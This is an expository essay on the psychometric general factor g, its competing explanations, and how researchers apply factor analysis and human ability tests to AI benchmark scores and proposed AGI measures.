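Spearman noticed that test scores correlated less strongly among typical children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists call the weakening of correlations as ability rises Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If this pattern continues up the scale, the most able people have the most uneven abilities, and a single overall level describes them less well. This matters for definitions of AGI that refer to the greatest scientists and artists, as Hassabis's does.

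Most of the evidence supports a modest decline in the correlations among test scores as ability rises. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that both correlations and g loadings decline with ability. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) cites a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren in which the first component of seven tests explained 43.6% of the variance among children with low verbal reasoning scores and 36.2% among those with high scores.

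*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) reports 34 estimates of how g's influence on a test score changes with ability, based on 17,979 American children followed from kindergarten to fifth grade. In 26 of the estimates, the influence was weaker among abler children, usually only slightly. It was stronger in two and did not clearly change in the other six. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) found less support for a weakening of g's influence with ability among British twins aged 7 to 10. The first component, which estimates g, explained more of the variation in scores in the low-ability group at every age, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

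Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed in a simulation that illness, low motivation or trouble with the language of the test could produce the effect, so it might not come from the structure of ability. A child who is ill will probably do badly on every test, which strengthens the correlations among low scorers. Sorjonen and colleagues add that two of the newer statistical signs of diminishing returns tend to conflict, because the same feature of the data makes one more likely and the other less likely. It's fairly well established that correlations are weaker among abler people, but less clear that talent makes people specialised. The Irish figures show a substantial general factor even among high scorers.

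### Four explanations for one set of correlations

Sorjonen and colleagues also collected the results of 415 competitors in the Olympic decathlon from 1948 to 2016. The correlations between the ten events averaged 0.418, almost the same as for the ten mental tests above, although a few pairs of events correlated negatively. Few people would conclude that decathletes have a single organ of athletic ability. Sprinting, hurdling and long jumping all need fast legs, and better training since 1948 has probably improved results in most events. Psychologists have proposed similarly varied explanations for the correlations between mental tests.

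One explanation for the correlations among test scores is that they have a common cause, g. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen, its best-known later defender, suggested it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare this kind of explanation to a set of cheap thermometers, whose readings agree because the temperature causes them all. The alternative is that g resembles an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause their success. Their main objection to the common-cause theory is that after a century its supporters still don't agree on what the cause is.

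**Sampling.** According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised by 1914 that the correlations among test scores did not require a general factor. He proposed that the mind contains a great many small elements, or "bonds", and that every test draws on some of them. The bonds could be inherited traits, habits or pieces of knowledge.

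Suppose there are 1,000 equally important elements, which vary independently from person to person, and each test uses 400 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 160 elements, since 40% of the first test's 400 will also be in the second. Their expected correlation is the number they share divided by the number each uses, 160/400 = 0.4. More generally, for N elements and two tests that use fractions p₁ and p₂ of them, the expected correlation is:

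N × p₁ × p₂ / √(N × p₁ × N × p₂) = √(p₁ × p₂)

Ten tests of this kind produce nearly the same table of correlations as ten tests with a common cause, and the first component again captures about 46% of the variance. But there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 elements contributes to all ten tests. A researcher can't tell from the correlations alone which kind of mind produced them. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), which fits both models to real data, calls them "statistically indistinguishable" although they describe the brain in radically different ways.

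In *A gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman, arguing that Thomson had only divided g into parts. On this view, an element that can help with any problem is already a small general ability, and √(p₁ × p₂) is just the product of two g loadings. Tredoux is right that the mathematics is the same in both models. But in Thomson's model a person's g is a count of their good elements, so it would be a mistake to look for it in the brain as a single mechanism. Tredoux's better objection is that Thomson never explained how the mind picks the right elements for a task and combines their work, though Spearman's mental energy doesn't explain that either.

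Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should draw on few elements, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability while sparing the rest. van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust enough to decide the matter.

**Process overlap.** In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised the sampling model by separating processes specific to one domain, such as language or spatial reasoning, from executive processes, such as controlling attention, which people use in many domains. In their model, verbal and spatial test scores correlate mainly because people use executive processes on both tests. This could also explain Spearman's law of diminishing returns, since someone with poor control of attention would do badly on almost everything, while differences among people with good control would depend more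 on specific skills.

**Mutualism.** The fourth explanation, which Han van der Maas and others proposed in 2006, is that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. The model borrows an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit each other:

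dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over all other abilities j.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- xᵢ is the level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ is its basic rate of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, which depends on the person's genes and environment.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

The first part of the equation describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at Kᵢ. The second part adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

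In this model the limits Kᵢ are uncorrelated, so the abilities have no common cause. Correlations develop because a high limit in one ability slightly raises every other ability. These effects can be very weak. With ten abilities whose limits vary equally, setting every Mᵢⱼ to about 0.07 makes all the final correlations 0.4. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations.

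### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using a single table of correlations, so they need to see what happens when abilities change. The explanations imply different effects of training.

| Explanation | A version that gives correlations of 0.4 | What training one ability should do for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Every test has a g loading of 0.63 | Nothing, unless the training raises g itself, which would improve them all |
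| Sampling | Each test uses a random 40% of the elements | Improve those that use the same elements |
| Process overlap | Depends on how much each test uses executive processes | Improve many of them only if the training strengthens executive processes |
| Mutualism | Ten abilities, each helping every other with a strength of 0.07 | Improve them slightly and gradually |

van der Maas and colleagues say that transfer from one ability to another is often weak and limited to related abilities. This counts against any theory in which ordinary practice raises g, but it fits a common cause that training doesn't affect, and it also fits the other three explanations. Even mutualism predicts little transfer. In the ten-ability example, permanently raising one ability by 10 points would eventually raise each of the others by only about 1.5. A training course lasting a few weeks could easily miss an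 effect that small, so weak transfer does not rule out mutualism.

Other evidence comes from following people as they develop. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on reasoning with visual patterns, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started out better at either ability gained more in the other. The researchers compared three models of these changes. In the first, growth in g drove both abilities. In the second, which they call investment theory, reasoning helped vocabulary but not the reverse. In the third, mutualism, each ability helped the other grow. Mutualism fitted the data best, with a calculated probability of over 99.99% of being the best of the three models.

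That probability is relative to only those three models, and the study used just two tests on two occasions. The average gains were small, about half a point on each test. Since nobody assigned the participants to learn more words, something else could have caused the pattern. For example, people with large vocabularies might be more likely to stay in education, which might improve their reasoning.

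Other evidence goes against mutualism. If abilities start out unrelated and gradually strengthen one another, g loadings should rise during childhood. Bardach and colleagues found no clear trend in g loadings between kindergarten and fifth grade. In their meta-analysis, however, Blum and Holling found that loadings increase with age. The two results conflict, perhaps partly because the meta-analysis wasn't limited to young children.

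Bardach and colleagues also found that specific abilities became more distinct as children went through school. When they entered kindergarten, their mathematics scores reflected almost no lasting mathematical ability apart from g. By fourth grade, the loading on a separate mathematical factor had risen to 0.41, compared with 0.84 on g. Reading, working memory and the ability to switch between rules showed similar increases. Children seem to become more specialised as they learn, even though g remains about as important.

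Looking at more than correlations might help distinguish the explanations. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), from an online notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, points out that if scores depend on a single factor, plotting people's expected scores on several tests should put everyone on one straight line. If scores depend on more elements than there are tests, the points could fall anywhere. This is difficult to check because real scores are noisy, and Shalizi presents it only as an idea that someone might develop. For now the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, and van der Maas and colleagues think that a common cause, sampling and mutualism might all contribute.

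### Why g does not measure how general people are

Even if psychologists proved that a common cause produces g, this would not settle the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis, because g describes differences between people. Suppose researchers add a test that every healthy adult passes, such as recognising a close friend's face in good light. Everyone gets the same score, so the scores can't correlate with anything, and g doesn't change. The same happens if they add a test that everyone fails, such as multiplying two 100-digit numbers in a second. Factor analysis therefore can't measure how much everyone can do or how much no one can do, which is what LeCun and Hassabis disagree about.

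If everyone in a population had identical abilities, there would be no general factor (g), even if each person were as versatile as anyone alive today. A species that could do only ten simple things could have a very strong g, if individuals who were good at one were also good at the rest. The size of g therefore does not measure how wide a range of abilities a population has.

Differences between people are also an unsafe guide to the structure of one mind. In an example from van der Maas and colleagues, the amount of training might explain much of the difference between strong and weak chess players, but it explains almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move. Similarly, a single factor in people's scores does not imply a single module in the brain.

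Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, apply this point to AI. They distinguish psychometric g, a property of a population, from neurocognitive g, a supposed general mechanism in the brain. They accept the first but consider the evidence for the second weak, so they advise AI researchers against trying to copy human intelligence by building one general-purpose mechanism. Their warning concerns designs that imitate the brain. Comparing a machine's performance with a person's doesn't require knowing how either works inside.

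### The defenders' reply and the evidence from animals

Defenders of g can answer that it is too consistent and too useful to be merely a summary. Psychologists with different theories have built different test batteries and found the same g, and it predicts education, job performance, health and lifespan. This success might seem surprising if many unrelated processes were responsible. But an economic index can also predict many things without causing them, and in the sampling model a person with many good elements would tend to do well in most parts of life.

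Defenders of g can also point to biology. Tredoux cites a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence among adults, and other researchers have linked g to working memory and processing speed. These links make it unlikely that g is purely a product of schooling or test design. However, a correlation of 0.4 means that brain size accounts for only 16% of the variance in intelligence, and Serpico and Frixione say that many of the reported links between g and the brain have been hard to replicate.

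In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues found that mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn others quickly too. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such studies in 2017 and concluded that the results for rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. Schooling, understanding of instructions and motivation to do well on exams can't be the whole explanation of the positive manifold, because mice show a similar pattern without them. Burkart and her colleagues also warned that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor in animals really represents general intelligence. Sampling or mutualism could produce such a factor in mice as well as in people.

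Some primate research compares whole species and asks whether those that are better at one kind of problem are also better at others. This is closer to what a benchmark for AGI requires. Correlations among human test scores can't reveal an ability that all humans share equally, but a comparison between humans and monkeys can. Even so, a high human score would show only that people are more capable than other primates on the chosen tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues would question who chose those tasks and why they exclude abilities such as echolocation.

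The same problem affects the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues took from CHC theory. Psychologists found those abilities by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to score high or low. An ability that all healthy adults have to about the same degree would have been hard to find this way, however essential it is. Keeping track of who said what in a short conversation may be an example. A machine could lack such abilities and still score well on all ten, which is Davis's worry about human tests in general. To complete the list, researchers would have to study how machines fail at tasks that people find too easy to include in a test.

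## Whether AI benchmark scores show a general factor

Researchers can apply factor analysis to any table of scores, and some have applied it to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI, as a test. Most of these studies find a general factor, often a larger one than psychologists find in people. The size of the factor depends heavily on which models the researchers compare, so a larger factor doesn't mean that AI is more general than people.

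### How large the factor is

The usual starting point is Ilić and Gignac (2024), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. According to Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, leaving 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. They tried to group the tests by human abilities from CHC theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit. They settled on a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

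Studies of newer models give similar or higher figures. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot of 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks Zhu chose, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance among them. Krakauer reports 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For humans, the figure is typically 40–60%.

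The research organisation Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller first component, which explains about half the variance, and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second component are good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The title calls this component "Claudiness" because a colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude models.

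Other researchers found several factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), including Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory, found three factors in the scores of 29 models and called them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks.

These counts depend partly on the rule for deciding which factors are real. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means that it captures more variance than a single test. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that factor, but parallel analysis would not, because random data could easily give an eigenvalue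 of up to 1.92. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and assumed that their eight skills were uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them like the one Thurstone eventually accepted. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and a smaller one | 66% of all variance |
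| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | One | 79% of all variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | One, perhaps two | About half of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | Five | 72% of shared variance |
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | 33% of shared variance |
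| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight | Not comparable |

The percentages of shared variance leave out whatever is specific to each test, so they aren't directly comparable with the other percentages. The table's eight rows also aren't fully independent evidence, because Ilić and Gignac's study and Kearns's study used versions of one leaderboard, and Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both used another.

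### Release dates and partial correlation

If a school tested all its pupils, aged 5 to 18, on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. The correlations would be much weaker within a single year group. Most studies of AI models resemble the test of the whole school. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

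A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related if a third variable stayed fixed. For benchmarks A and B and release date D, the formula is:

r(A, B with D fixed) = (r_AB − r_AD × r_BD) / √((1 − r_AD²) × (1 − r_BD²))

Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.81, and that each correlates at 0.9 with release date. Their partial correlation, controlling for release date, is (0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.19, which is zero. Among models released on the same day, a good score on one benchmark would then not help predict the score on the other, although 0.81 looks like strong evidence of a common ability.

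Real benchmarks are less extreme. In Krakauer's data, release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. A first component that captures 90% of the variance implies an average correlation between benchmarks of almost 0.88. If date explained 60% of the variance in each, the typical partial correlation would be (0.88 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.7. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's own trend, the correlations averaged 0.71. All ten stayed positive, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance, so release date strengthens the factor but does not fully account for it.

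Zhu made the same adjustment with more models and got a less certain result. Release date explained about half of the general factor's variance, and removing its effect cut the factor's share of shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so the drop may be due to chance. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points.

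### Model size

For many open models, researchers know the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Kearns used this number as a measure of size in a study of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between scores on the parts from 0.64 to 0.48. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns included size in the statistical model and allowed for the way scores level off near 0% and 100%, the analysis instead found three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor mostly reflected model size.

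The results don't fully support this. Kearns also ran a version that allowed for the levelling-off but ignored size, and the factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the split came from rescaling the scores, and controlling for size added little. Rescaling does not always have this effect. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the 2026 leaderboard, the first factor's share rose to 92%. Still, Kearns' work shows that a technical choice few readers would think to ask about can make a dominant factor appear or disappear.

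In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from the leaderboard that Kearns used. They compared six possible factor structures and preferred one in which every question depends on a general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, even after they controlled for who had submitted a model and how its developers had tuned it. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly depended on size.

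Hardy and colleagues also point out that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies or blends of a few base models. Treating the entries as thousands of independent cases makes the estimates look more precise than they are and biases them toward the base models with the most variants.

Both studies find that model size matters, but they interpret it differently. If larger models do better at everything because they have more general ability, adjusting for size also removes the ability that the researchers are looking for. The adjustment is still useful for the narrower question of whether models of the same size and date differ along one main dimension. Krakauer's figures suggest that models of the same date do.

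### Shared training and tuning to the tests

Models can also resemble one another because of how companies make them. Krakauer notes that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that laboratories work to raise their scores on known benchmarks. Human test-takers also share schools and textbooks, but companies revise their models every few months to do better on the same tests.

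Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Developers work on all of them because customers want them all, and the companies with the most money and experience make the most progress on each. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

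The difference matters for AGI. In the deep world, a model with a high general score should do well at a job its developers never thought of, while in the contingent world it might be very bad at that job until someone collected the right training data. The general factor alone can't show which outcome to expect.

Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Hardy and colleagues similarly found that, after accounting for the general factor, skill at following instructions depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned a model. Some kinds of tuning that improved this skill were associated with lower scores on a test of reasoning about stories. However, Epoch AI also found that scores on benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly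 (median 0.68) as scores on benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79). One might expect a larger gap if each ability needed entirely separate work, although a company that worked equally hard on every ability could produce the same pattern.

Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual task and checking whether the general factor predicts their scores. But it points out that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

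### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a change over time. Krakauer grouped the models into four periods and calculated the first component of scores on four benchmarks for each period.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
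| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that companies had all been building larger models with more data, and then began to specialise. But the period contains only four models, too few even for a parallel analysis, and Krakauer calls the conclusions provisional. Even if four benchmarks had nothing in common, scores from four models would give a first component of about 60% on average by chance. The figure of 64% is therefore almost no evidence of whether the factor weakened.

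A second comparison, with five benchmarks and seven models per period, gives stronger evidence of the fall. The first component's share of the variance dropped from 92% to 77%, and both figures are well above what chance would produce. Seven models is still a small sample, though, and one or two unusual ones could account for much of the change.

Krakauer offers further evidence of specialisation, but arithmetic alone would produce a similar result. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this to mean that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, for example knowledge at the expense of programming. However, the five tests load about equally on the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on some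 tests has to be below it on others, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The pattern among the remaining correlations could still be meaningful, as competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

In Zhu's snapshot from July 2026, when reasoning models were common, the first component explains 79% of the variance, far above the human range, so later data do not show a collapse. Zhu and Krakauer used different benchmarks, so the two figures do not form a trend. Comparisons over a longer time are also hard, because once every leading model scores above 90% on a test, the scores hardly vary and the test adds almost nothing to the analysis.

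### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac ask in their article's subtitle whether their factor indicates artificial general intelligence or achievement. Achievement means acquired knowledge and skills, while intelligence includes the ability to reason about new problems, called fluid intelligence. A person who has memorised a phrasebook and a person who picks up languages quickly might get the same mark on a vocabulary test. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac favoured achievement because they found little sign of fluid intelligence.

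Among people with similar schooling, a high score on a knowledge test is some evidence of ability to learn, because they all had roughly the same chance to learn the material. AI models have had very different amounts of training, so a high score may reflect more data and computing power. This is why Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, which involve finding the missing piece of a visual pattern; a memory game about finding tokens hidden in boxes; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor extends some way beyond the usual tasks.

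The picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid intelligence, was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09 with the general factor. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result does not show that the two are unrelated. The low figure may also have more to do with how well the models perceive images than with how well they reason, as they did worse on pictures than on text in all three tests, and some described shapes that were not there.

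Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step office tasks measure a distinct ability. If they did, they should form their own factor, but they did not by the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then predicted each of the four from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variance, and a three-factor summary of them explained 81%. This small gain appeared real with the methods that predicted best, but it reversed with another family of methods. The three-factor summary also predicted most of the ordinary benchmarks better than the average did, so the gain was not specific to the work-related ones.

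One overall score is therefore a good guide to which existing models will do well on simulated office work. This doesn't show that the score measures the ability to do a job, because Zhu predicted benchmarks from other benchmarks, three of which were always work-related too.

### Measuring generality without a population

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of the field, object to importing g from psychology at all. Since g describes differences within a population, it depends on who is in that population. This is a problem with AI because companies decide which models exist, which to release and which scores to publish. Adding a few old or tiny models to the sample can make the factor larger without changing any other model.

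*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) avoids this by measuring how a single system's successes are distributed over tasks of increasing difficulty. A perfectly general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. One program solves all 50 tasks in the lowest five levels and nothing harder. Another solves five tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do all the chess problems and nothing else. Both solve 50 tasks, so they are equally capable in total, but the first is general up to level five and the second is a specialist. Factor analysis of either program's scores alone could not show whether that program was general or specialized.

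Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured capability and generality in people, other animals and AI systems, and found that some agents showed high capability despite being very specialised.

The result depends on how researchers rank the tasks by difficulty, because different tasks are hard for people and for machines. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, people solved 81% of the picture version of Raven's matrices but only about 44% of a version made of letters and symbols, whereas the models generally did better with text. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had roughly the same order of difficulty across conditions as people. For the other eight, the order did not match the human one or was partly reversed. Those eight would look specialised on a scale based on human mistakes, because they would fail many tasks ranked as easy and pass many ranked as hard. People would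 look specialised on a scale based on those models' mistakes, for the same reason.

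## Scoring AI systems on human ability tests

Factor analysis needs many models, but judging whether a particular system is AGI requires a score for that system alone. Hendrycks and colleagues test a model on tasks adapted from human test batteries and add up the points. In October 2025, they scored GPT-4, released in 2023, at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

### How the AGI score works

The table gives both models' scores, out of 10, on each of the ten CHC abilities.

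| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the missing piece of a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
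| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy out a passage | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into smaller parts and set a pass mark for many of them. On Raven's matrices, for example, a model earns no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point between the 50th and 90th, and two at the 90th or above. Graders can write their own questions instead of using a fixed set, and can reword them to catch memorised answers. This makes it harder for companies to train a model to the test, but two graders could give the same model different totals.

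As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official score. At least one of GPT-5's gaps looks smaller now. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which the test measures with the same kind of card-sorting game that Haznitrama and colleagues used. More of the models they tested reached the human range on this game than on either of their other two tests. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which Hendrycks and colleagues link to adaptation, as solved.

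There is less evidence about long-term memory. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd predicts that GPT-5.4 will beat GPT-5's total score, especially on memory, if it runs in an agentic harness (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). This raises the question of whether memory that depends on such software should count.

### Memory with and without tools

In one test of storage, a grader introduces several invented people, lets 48 hours' worth of other experience go by, and then asks who the botanist is in a new session with external tools switched off. GPT-5 scored zero on every part of the storage test. chrhenning explains in *Continual Learning* that models can't update their own weights after deployment. They have only their context, the text they can refer to while answering, and they lose information when it overflows.

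Developers work around this by making the context very long, or by adding a search system that finds relevant documents and adds them to the context. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and exclude them from the memory tests. If tools were allowed and worked perfectly, they could add up to ten points for storage and four for not inventing facts, raising GPT-5's total from 57% to as much as 71%.

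Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts take a lot of computing and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also say that searching a database of documents can't replace learning from private interactions. These objections are plausible, but they are predictions about performance, which graders could check by leaving the tools on and lengthening the delay. The rule against tools also has exceptions. Graders leave search on for questions about current affairs, and Hendrycks and colleagues would welcome a memory module that continually adjusted the model's weights. So an add-on that changes the weights can count as memory, but a file of notes can't.

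The stricter rule makes sense for measuring what the model itself can do, but it is less useful for judging whether the system could manage a project, since human project managers also keep notes.

### Adding up an uneven profile

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. They add up to 57, but adding them assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that the total can hide a serious failure.

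Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an alternative that penalises imbalance. It uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, and p controls how far a high score can offset a low one. When p = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score. A system with two abilities, scored at 90% and 10%, would have an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30%, a harmonic mean of 18% and a minimum of 10%. If both scores were 50%, all four figures would be 50%.

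Because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, the geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum of its scores are all zero. One point for memory storage would raise its total from 57% to 58% but its geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

To avoid relying on a single value of p, Fourati averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. The result is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
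| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all values from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's ordinary average is 58% here because Fourati used the total from the first version of the AGI definition. The geometric mean of 16% is an artefact of an arbitrary choice. Any zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. With GPT-5's current scores, this gives a geometric mean of about 15%, but replacing the zero with one thousandth would give 31%, and with one trillionth, 4%.

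Fourati's measure also gives some odd rankings. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38%, slightly less than a system that scored 40% on everything. The first system could have amnesia but excel at mathematics, writing and music, while the second would be mediocre at all three. It is hard to see why the second should count as closer to AGI.

The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning, including 0 out of 1 for adaptation. When Fourati used an unweighted geometric mean within reasoning as well, the reasoning score fell from 70% to 5%. If someone divided the test into enough small parts, almost any system would fail one of them and get a score near zero. A system can also get a zero for an ability it partly has. On Raven's matrices, a zero can mean performance just below the human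 average.

In support of the measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. But the percentage of puzzles a model solves doesn't measure how far it is along the way to AGI, and the figures would not have been as close if the puzzles had been slightly easier.

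### What human data say about the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give ten abilities equal weight, which they describe as agnosticism about which abilities matter most. A scheme based on human correlations would probably give extra weight to on-the-spot reasoning, because it strongly predicts people's scores on other mental tests. They chose not to do this because the same correlation might not hold for AI. The weighting still depends on how they divide the abilities. Three of the ten are kinds of memory, so memory counts for 30% of the total and on-the-spot reasoning for 10%.

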